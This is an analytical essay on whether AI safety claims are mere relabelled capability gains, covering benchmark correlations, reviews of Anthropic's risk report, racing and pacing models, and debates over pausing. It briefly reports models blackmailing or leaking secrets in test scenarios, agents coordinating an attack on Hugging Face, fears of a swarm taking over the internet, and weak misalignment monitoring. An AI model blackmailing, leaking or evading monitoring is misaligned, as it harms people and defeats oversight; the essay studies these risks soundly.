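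Safety training can improve a score by itself even if that score correlates highly with capabilities across models. When Zhu and colleagues turned up the alignment setting on Qwen and Llama, both models got better at avoiding common falsehoods, while their general knowledge hardly changed. The comparison was fair because it compared each model with itself. Ren and colleagues accept this kind of comparison in principle, but doubt that researchers will stick to it once a test becomes popular and they can easily get a higher score by using a bigger model.

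Their criticism of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems that know more than they do, is weaker for a similar reason. They point out that two datasets used in this research, QuALITY and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions), are capability tests. But an oversight experiment can use hard questions to test whether a person who doesn't know the answer can get it from a model that does, which is different from measuring how well the model scores alone.

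### Newer models

The models in the 2024 study are now very old. Later researchers have mostly tested agents, and they too have found that capability is a poor guide to safety.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared capability, measured by two tests of knowledge, with three kinds of behaviour in up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. More capable models tended to do better at customer-service tasks for a shop (a correlation of +0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). They tended to behave worse in fictional scenarios that tempted them to blackmail someone or leak secrets (−0.44). Resistance to jailbreaks had almost no relation to capability (+0.08).

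When the researchers added more models, the last two figures shifted to −0.16 and +0.34. The company that made a model seemed to matter more. Among models of similar capability, it accounted for about a third of the differences in rank on the blackmail scenarios and more than half on jailbreaks. If safety came automatically with capability, models from different companies should have been much more alike, though these results don't show why the companies differ.

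*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) found a weak correlation of 0.239 between the general skill of agents that operate phones and how often they chose safely at a risky moment. Comparing two of the agents shows this more clearly. Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 were almost equally good at ordinary phone tasks (53.0% and 52.8%), but when they took a relevant action at a risky moment, Claude chose the safe one 88.0% of the time and MobileAgent 31.4%. The study covered only eight agents, and small samples can mislead. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found what looked like a trade-off between two safety tests (−0.64), but it disappeared with 18 models (+0.02).

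The most recent results come from *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of how 15 models handle human rights in people's everyday lives. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. GPT-6.1-sol was the most capable model by more than half a point, but it was barely safer than Kimi-K2.6, which scored over a point lower on capability.

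Targeted work seems to help. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, reports that safety training made agents much less vulnerable than growth in general capability would have predicted. In Li and colleagues' ranking, some developers' newer models were both more capable and safer than their older ones. This is compatible with the review's finding, because those developers may have deliberately improved safety as well as capability.

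### Safe because it is weak

A model can also score as safe because it is less capable. One of the tests that Wang and colleagues used gives an agent a harmful task and deducts points for each part it completes, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smallest of the 18 models, scored as the safest on this test. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes the same point with GPT-5, which might count as less safe than GPT-2 because it can help design a weapon and GPT-2 cannot.

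Claims about a whole company can have the same problem. In August 2026, Anthropic published a long assessment of the risks from its models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the part about misalignment for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

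So "the risk from our models is low" can be true even if the developer has achieved little on safety. It will become less true as the models improve, unless the safeguards improve too. On this evidence, capability and safety worked against each other, which is a problem for anyone who applies the capability version of the argument to catastrophic risk.

Anthropic made its argument publicly in its *Risk Report* (2026), where the misalignment section begins by claiming that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The company rates it only "somewhat likely" that it could prevent a catastrophe if a model had serious misalignment that nobody had noticed. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, the company also raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and disclosed that a gap in one of its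 filters had gone unnoticed for eleven months. A company interested only in publicity would have left that out. It would be safety-washing to quote the "low" rating in a sales pitch as proof that the safeguards work.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as fairly lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any passage, but it cut nothing.

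It used that power more in November, when METR studied how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That may well be a good safety reason, but the company would also have a commercial reason to withhold the information, and readers can't tell which mattered more. The evaluators could still publish their main conclusions. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

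### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics accused it of using safety as publicity in *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, whose researchers had led the work on benchmarks. The signatories conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They say it warns of AI that improves itself and escapes human control, "yet races to build it first". They also accuse it of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for regulation that suited it.

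Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, the Center's newsletter, counted more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November. The signatories disagree about almost everything else. Nate Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for many years. Guillaume Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos, is a leading figure in a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible, and Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, names him alongside Nobel and Turing prize winners. Some signatories run AI companies of their own. One faction's grudge is unlikely to explain a statement signed by such a broad group, but its members may have signed for opposite reasons, some because they think safety rules are a racket and others because they think Anthropic's rules are far too weak.

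According to the text introducing the statement, Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but Anthropic differs in presenting itself as a safety company and gaining from doing so. The Center for AI Safety's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), likewise criticizes the gap between the company's branding and its conduct. This criticism would not apply to a company that never mentioned safety, even if it behaved worse.

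Part of the charge is well supported. Anthropic did drop its promise to pause, and it has told investors that competition may push capabilities ahead of safety measures. The signatories' claim that it weakened its pledges "quietly" is harder to defend, because the company published the new version of its policy. Anthropic has also made decisions that cost it money, such as holding Mythos back. It may oversell those sacrifices, but they rule out the idea that its safety is only branding.

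Anthropic's answer to such criticism is the race to the top, the theory that a leading company's good safety practice pushes its rivals to match it. A spokesperson quoted in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) said the company had tried to show that it is possible "to build AI carefully and succeed commercially". Amodei had given a fuller version in his October reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprints, writing that a company can pull its rivals up far more effectively if it is itself "at the frontier".

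If that is right, building one of the best models in the world is part of a safety strategy, but a company with no interest in safety would do the same. Anthropic can therefore use the theory to describe almost any capability gain as a contribution to safety, which is the labelling problem again at the scale of a whole company. The theory could still be true, but that depends on whether rivals copy the good practices, and Anthropic's position at the frontier is not evidence that they do.

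Many of Anthropic's old allies no longer accept the theory. Seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, mostly because they thought OpenAI took safety too lightly, and they had a safety team before they had a product. Nolan writes that some prominent people in AI safety, once among the company's closest allies, have openly broken with it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now helps set safety benchmarks for AI companies, told her that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the day the shares began trading, Daniela Amodei, the company's president, praised its "safety-first" culture at the Nasdaq in New York. More than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's San Francisco headquarters, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety.

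Former employees also told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep that culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people. Even if the founders were sincere, a description of the company from 2021 could now work as publicity because nobody has updated it.

### Telling real safety claims from relabelled ones

The simplest test is whether a developer would still do the work if it did nothing for the product. Anthropic's strict filter against biological weapons would probably pass. Work to stop a model from inventing facts would fail, because it improves the product and any developer has reason to do it. Work that fails this test can still make people safer, but it isn't evidence that the company puts safety first.

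Nobody can observe what a company would have done in other circumstances, so the best evidence comes from times when safety and the product conflicted. Even that evidence may be unclear, as it was when Anthropic relaxed its biological safeguards.

When a developer cites test results as evidence of progress on safety, the question is whether a larger model would have scored as well with no extra safety work. Ren and colleagues want developers to publish how strongly scores on each safety test correlate with capability, and to claim a safety improvement only when safety has improved more than capability has. A developer can also train two copies of the same model, one with the safety method and one without, and report the difference in their scores.

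Another check is whether a useless system could pass. R-Judge is a benchmark in which models read records of agents' actions and decide whether they were safe. A program that answers "unsafe" every time scores 0.69 out of 1 on its main measure, F1, and Wang and colleagues found that this beat five of the 21 models they tested. An agent that fails at everything would do well on many tests of harmful behaviour, so a good safety result should come with evidence that the model can do the task.

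METR's review suggests asking why the risk is low, and whether that reason will still hold for the next model. If the risk is low because the model can't yet do something harmful, the reason won't hold for long. A developer that tried to make the model do it, and whose monitoring caught the attempt, has a reason that could hold longer, provided the monitoring keeps up with new models.

Finally, someone outside the company must be able to discover if the claim is wrong. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that AI companies do not usually make safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. They report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on them. The safety goals on which Anthropic grades itself have a similar weakness.

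A developer might write, "This is our safest model yet, with 40% fewer factual errors," which could be true of almost any new model. It might instead write, "An outside laboratory found that the model gave useful help with 2% of dangerous biology requests, compared with 9% for a copy without the new training. It also refused twice as many harmless requests as the copy did." An outsider could check this second claim, and making the model larger would not alone produce the result. A hospital could also see that the training makes the model more likely to refuse its harmless requests.

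## Whether the claim encourages racing and weakens the case for a pause

A developer can describe its safety work accurately and still bring dangerous systems closer, because work that makes AI more useful gives people a reason to build more of it. Some critics therefore object to the claim that safety serves capabilities, even where it is true, saying that it encourages companies to race and makes a pause sound unnecessary.

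### Training from human feedback

People have argued about this most concretely over training from human feedback, the method that OpenAI used on InstructGPT and later on ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, who helped develop it at OpenAI, defended the work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) He thought researchers could hardly make progress on harder alignment problems until somebody had put the basic solutions into practice. He also gave several reasons to think that the work had barely hastened AI:

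- Few people work on safety and they are not trying to speed AI up, so their accidental contribution to capabilities should be a small part of the total.
- Other developers would have adopted the method, or something cruder that worked nearly as well, once it mattered commercially.
- Without it, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been more abrupt once they realised their mistake.

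Christiano guessed that his work on feedback and early language models put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, though outside the top ten. He thought the work had brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer.

A commenter on the post thought the effect was far larger, because ChatGPT had set Google and Microsoft racing each other and this training was almost the only thing that separated ChatGPT from GPT-3. The commenter estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano replied that people were mostly reacting to a convenient chat window and to earlier progress they had not noticed. The two also had different totals in mind. If the world was investing $200–500 billion a year in AI, as the commenter assumed, $10 billion was an increase of only 2–5%, which Christiano could accept. He estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought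 powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, while the commenter thought the extra investment had brought it forward by 8 to 16 weeks.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot soon seemed to be a test. It was so aggressive towards users that the commenter called it "economically unviable", and outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without human feedback. But another commenter thought Microsoft had trained it badly, because it kept repeating itself, which earlier models without feedback training had not done.

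All of these figures are guesses, and even the highest is under four months. The number of companies that joined the race may matter more than the length of time, since each new competitor makes AI harder to regulate.

The dispute is awkward for advocates of a negative alignment tax who cite feedback training as proof that safety makes AI useful. If the training made ChatGPT a success, it also helped to start the race. If other developers would soon have done the same thing for profit, the training sped up very little, but safety researchers then deserve little credit for AI's usefulness.

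Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), extends the charge to much of alignment research. He argues that practical alignment work makes AI more attractive to investors and more acceptable to governments, and so speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. He also doubts that alignment removes the danger, because a system that understands biology well enough to cure diseases could also help create them, and people can strip out its safeguards. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful to someone trying to produce a pandemic agent.

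Christiano thinks it would be unwise to slow AI down by refusing to make it do what people want. He compares this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public rejects new ones.

The charge that safety work speeds up AI is strongest for the work that best supports the claim that safety serves capabilities, such as training a model not to invent facts. A filter that blocks dangerous questions can hardly speed up AI, except by reassuring governments.

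### How competitors can use up a safety gain

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how competition affects safety. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The enmity between teams, *e*, also ranges from 0 to 1. At 0, a team does not mind if a rival wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

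Suppose the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *d* raises its chance of winning by *d*/*µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases it has added *d* to the risk of disaster. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

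*se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. When *µ* and *e* both equal 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

The model includes an alignment tax, because each team subtracts its safety from its score. If the no-cost version of the claim were true, no team would gain by cutting safety, and this race would be harmless. Even a lower tax would help. If complete safety lowered a team's score by half a point instead of a whole one, cutting safety would improve its chances of winning only half as much. Five teams would then choose a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2, and the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 60%.

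That supports people who want to reduce what developers give up for safety. But the teams in this model cannot respond to a safer method by building something more ambitious. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) explores a model in which they can. Developers choose how much risk to accept, and a riskier system performs better if it does not cause a disaster. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, by Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Trager, considers a breakthrough that makes every system safer at the same level of performance. Each company can then aim for higher performance to beat its rivals, and together they may use up the whole gain in safety. Researchers call this risk compensation, as when a cyclist rides faster because she is wearing a helmet.

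How much a new safety method reduces risk depends on how much developers speed up in response. Let speed be the amount of capability that developers add in a year, and let hazard be the chance of a catastrophe for each unit they add. The yearly risk is then roughly speed times hazard. A method that halves the hazard would roughly halve the yearly risk if speed stayed the same, but would leave it about where it was if developers doubled their speed.

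| Situation | Speed | Hazard | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new method | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Developers speed up a little | 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| Developers double their speed | 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Developers more than double their speed | 2.5 | 0.05 | 0.125 |

In the last row, a method that makes each step half as dangerous leaves the world in more danger. Modeling Cooperation thinks a result like this is "highly unlikely to apply in practice". In the model by Trager and colleagues, it happens only if the new method works at every level of performance and the winner is determined by a particular formula. Companies are more likely to use up part of the gain in safety, or at worst all of it.

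Risk compensation also fails when developers cannot go any faster, perhaps because they have run out of chips. A safer method then reduces the risk. Safety research may therefore help most when companies are reckless, because they are already going as fast as they can. Somewhat careful companies can still speed up, and a modest safety gain may tempt them to do so. A very large gain still helps, because they reach their top speed before the added risk cancels it out. A legal speed limit would also stop companies from offsetting safety gains by speeding up.

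The model leaves out safety methods that themselves make higher performance possible, the kind emphasized in the capability version of the claim. Modeling Cooperation expects some risk compensation with these methods too, even among companies that had reached their limit.

### When safety research favours restraint

Safety research can also make companies more willing to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that each choose a speed at every moment, from a full stop to a full race. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or society's readiness, rises at a steady rate. When the leading company's capability is above the threshold, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

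If that risk is low, the only stable outcome is a race. If it is high, the companies pace themselves without any government telling them to, because neither wants to lose everything. If it is in between, either outcome can last. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain.

Different kinds of safety work can therefore have opposite effects on racing. A better emergency shutdown might make it less dangerous to be ahead of the threshold, which would encourage racing. Faster alignment research would raise the threshold sooner, giving companies more reason to wait. But a race would still be possible even if safety research advanced almost as fast as the companies could. The companies in the model also care only about their own profits, so they accept more danger than the public would.

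The two models give opposite results on openness. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information increases the risk. If two teams learn each other's capabilities, their chance of disaster can rise from 50% to 67%. Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes pacing harder, because a company can build a hidden lead before its rival reacts. In their model, companies watch and respond to each other for years, while Armstrong's teams choose only once. Real AI companies release models every few months and study each other closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's newer model is probably the better guide here.

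In both models the companies calculate coolly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had real people choose between safe and unsafe development, to test whether the level of risk, their attitude to risk or their position in the race mattered most. It found that falling behind mattered most. If executives behave the same way, hearing that AI has become safer may affect them less than hearing that a rival has pulled ahead.

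Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares the effects of safety work and slowing down. His model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies race through this period in 18 months, devoting half their computing power to capability research and 5% to safety, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If every company had to devote 25% to safety but could still race, the chance would fall to 53.6%. If they all followed a common rule on how much capability research to do, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 4.1%. A company that slowed down alone would reduce the risk much less.

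Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He does not present it as an estimate, and his figures show what follows from the scenario. He also applies the model to a real agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In his model, the audits could reduce risk, but the accord would not slow the race because each company would gain as much as before by going faster.

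### The race to the top

Anthropic's theory of a race to the top relies on competition to spread good practice. In his November essay, Amodei writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes apply similar pressure, and other companies can adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes. He adds that "race to the top" does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

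This mechanism can spread only practices that recruits or customers notice, and a rival will copy one only if copying it would hurt less than losing those people. A published risk report might meet both conditions, but a year without new models almost certainly would not. Anthropic has dropped its own promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind.

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks resemble Anthropic's, but *Two Anthropics*, a post on a personal blog, points out that large companies under similar pressure from regulators might have developed similar policies anyway. The same doubt applies to a later example. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and he notes that the White House accord then recommended similar steps for the whole industry. But the attack on Hugging Face had already given every company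 a reason to want outside checks, regardless of what Anthropic did.

Leading also speeds up the whole field, as Amodei admits, and this could cancel out the benefit of a good example. Nobody has measured either effect, but if Anthropic's example made the whole field 20% less hazardous and competition from Anthropic made it 25% faster, the risk would be unchanged by the earlier calculation (0.8 × 1.25 = 1).

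Amodei also says that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that if a company can pull others up from second place, the theory gives it less reason to be first. He writes that Anthropic is running two races at once, one to superintelligence and one to the top, and drawing its rivals into both. He thinks this is a bad trade because Anthropic's idea of the top is still "woefully inadequate". He likes the recruiting effect, but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic might praise a practice they don't much care about, which would give rivals a false idea of what attracts staff.

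Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that he does not believe AI can be safely scaled, and that people who work on scaling it "are doing something wrong". If he is right, rivals who copied Anthropic's precautions would still be heading for disaster.

### Continue or stop

The precondition version does not settle whether development should pause. People can build two opposite arguments on it:

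- **The argument for continuing:** AI's benefits depend on safety. Safety research will keep up with capabilities. So development should continue.
- **The argument for stopping:** AI's benefits depend on safety. Safety research is not keeping up. So development should stop until it does.

Both start from the claim that safety makes AI's benefits possible, and they differ only over whether safety research is keeping up. Someone who makes that claim has therefore not taken a side. Listeners may still think the speaker has, since "safety is the enabler" sounds as if the safety already exists or soon will.

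Daniel Castro's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*, published by the Center for Data Innovation on 16 September 2026, argues that AI development should continue. Castro was responding to two Anthropic researchers. Jacob Coxon had resigned with a warning about extinction, and Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, had put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Castro replies that no historical record or tested model could produce such a number. He says extinction would require a long chain of events, and researchers have seen only some of them, in controlled settings. He also points out that earlier fears, such as that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole, did not come true. He wants governments and companies to invest in testing, containment, monitoring and alignment research while development continues. More capable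 AI, he adds, would give safety researchers better tools, so slowing its development could also slow safety research.

Castro is right that the 10% is a judgement, not a measurement. But without a way to calculate the danger, nobody can show that it is small enough to accept. Waiting to see the whole chain happen isn't an option either, because by then it would be too late. The comparison with the collider is also weak. Physicists could point to billions of years of higher-energy cosmic rays striking the Earth without destroying it, but there is no such natural experiment for superintelligence.

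His point about tools is better, but it supports having capable models more than replacing them quickly. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) observes that if developers replace their models twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to use each one before a more dangerous one arrives. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.) A researcher who wanted better tools and time to use them might prefer to keep today's models longer.

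Kokotajlo argues for stopping because he thinks AI cannot be scaled safely. He wants the leading companies to stop using their vast computing power to improve models, which Mills notes would force a slowdown. Amodei believes AI can be built safely, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He and Kokotajlo agree that safety is a precondition but disagree about whether it is achievable. Nielsen argues that even successful alignment would not secure AI's benefits, because a perfectly obedient AI could still help somebody destroy the world.

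One can even defend slowness as a way of going faster. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) sums up the idea as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". This could be true if a year of caution prevented an accident that would have led governments to shut the industry down for a decade, since that would save nine years overall. But the argument depends on guesses about how likely such an accident is and how people would react to it.

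Stopping helps only if people make good use of the time. Gan's model separates the danger of training a stronger system from the danger of using the present one. If safety knowledge never improved and all the danger came from use, slowing down would increase the danger, because people would be exposed for longer at each level of capability. In his main scenario, a year of safety research removes about 64% of the hazard at every later level. He did not measure that figure but chose it so that the model would reproduce another part of the AI Futures Project's scenario. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) states, "Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard." The arguments for continuing and for stopping both depend on that productivity.

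### From rejecting a pause to asking for pacing

Someone who uses the enabler frame can come to favour slowing down, as Amodei has. In 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that this "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He says researchers can learn a great deal from today's models.

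That is a good reason to think alignment researchers would have gained little from a pause in 2023, but a weaker reason to think the same of society. Amodei lists time for public deliberation among the benefits of pacing, and legislators could have started on that without a more deceptive model. His reasoning also implies that slowing down is most useful when models are most powerful, which is when companies have the most money at stake.

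By September 2026, two things had changed his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together with a devotion that alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, common limits on speed among companies in democracies, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments.

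In November, Amodei outlined a law that would include speed limits to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development. But he still rejected a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can make it safe.

These positions are consistent if pacing differs from pausing, but the two are closer than they sound. Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training, but that companies must take "adequate time to align and safeguard their models". If adequate time were three years, a company would have to hold back its next model for three years, which most people would call a pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the pacing strategy includes pauses, since a leader that gets too far ahead stops until safety research or its rival catches up. Some of Amodei's objections to a pause also apply to pacing. For example,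 a foreign rival could take advantage of either, though it would gain less from a slowdown than from a full stop.

### Whether pacing costs the companies anything

Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI". Advantage is relative, so keeping it doesn't mean that nothing is sacrificed. If three runners slow down equally, they finish in the same order, but later.

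The delay would still cost money. In Gan's model, companies that follow the common rule reach the end 51 months later than companies that race. At his discount rate of 0.25% a month, that makes the prize worth about 12% less to whoever wins it. Each company should readily accept that loss to cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 4.1%, but the trade would be much less attractive if racing were nearly safe. The model also leaves out what companies earn from customers along the way. A company that had promised to pay for computing regardless of demand could get into financial trouble even if it kept its place in the race.

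Delay would also harm people outside the industry. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, some people would die because of a delay of a year or two. Pacing may still save far more people than it harms, and Amodei's view of the risks implies that it would.

So Amodei has kept the precondition version and given up the no-cost version. He has also narrowed the capability version, because he now says that capability improvements must slow down so that safety can catch up. His commercial version no longer requires caution to be profitable for a company that acts alone. He claims only that a company need not fall behind if its rivals are cautious too. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) gives some support for this. When the risk of disaster is high compared with profits,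 the companies in its model want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. But when they cannot observe each other well, each holds out in the hope that the other will stop first. That helps explain why his plan starts with evaluators who can verify what companies are doing.

He could easily make his claim honest by saying, "If we all slow down together, nobody has to lose their place, but everyone will get the benefits later." Someone who heard only that pacing sacrifices no commercial advantage could miss that the benefits would be delayed.

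### Critics of pacing

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing manifestos by technology executives, thinks Amodei is sincere but that his concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. Karpf argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. He also objects to Amodei's comparison of the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors have power because the government requires their presence and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators invited by a company lack that power, and they may hope to work for the company one day at several times their current salary.

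In the newsletter that introduced the article, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf makes the point more generally, writing that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned". This contradicts the commercial version of the claim.

Karpf's doubts about evaluators have some support, since Anthropic later cut important evidence from one of METR's reports. Amodei's plan partly answers those doubts. He asks governments to make evaluators compulsory at other leading companies, and a law could give evaluators powers they lack when a company invites them in. Karpf goes too far on self-interest. Safety and self-interest do sometimes coincide, as when a company fixes an error that customers hate. Anthropic's delay in November is also hard to reconcile with the view that safety always comes second, although the rise in its shares makes the delay a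 weak test.

Other critics suspect that pacing serves the companies' own interests. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions in a race to build the biggest models "may not be the best sales pitch". Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that the call for pacing may be sincere, but adds that the leading companies could use the time to catch up with their own models' advances.

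Karpf and these critics cannot all be entirely right. If slowing down is good business, then self-interest and moral concern both support it. That makes Amodei's claim that companies would not lose by slowing down easier to believe, but weaker evidence of his sincerity. A policy that benefits the person who proposes it can still be wise, but the public has more reason to check his argument instead of taking his word for it.

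### Whether the message changes support for a pause

None of these models or essays measures how the enabler frame affects an audience. Critics fear that people who hear that safety and progress go together will see no need to stop. The opposite is also plausible, since someone who wants AI's benefits might support a pause she would otherwise have opposed if she learns that those benefits depend on safety.

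Events in September 2026 give a little support to the second possibility. Amodei presented slowing down as the way to secure AI's benefits, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon backed the idea. According to Fudenberg and Koh, more than 1,300 computer scientists also signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on the tools that pacing would need. But the speed of AI progress and the attack on Hugging Face may have persuaded these people more than any choice of words. They also endorsed pacing rather than a pause, and a politician who has agreed to pacing might feel no need to consider a pause.

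An experiment could separate these effects. Researchers could randomly assign people to read "Safety makes AI's benefits possible", the same sentence followed by "and making AI safe will take time", or nothing. They could then ask everyone whether they supported a pause and whether they thought safety would slow AI down. If the short sentence reduced support for a pause, mainly among people who thought safety would not slow AI down, the critics would be right about both the harm and its cause. Adding the clause about time might then prevent that harm.
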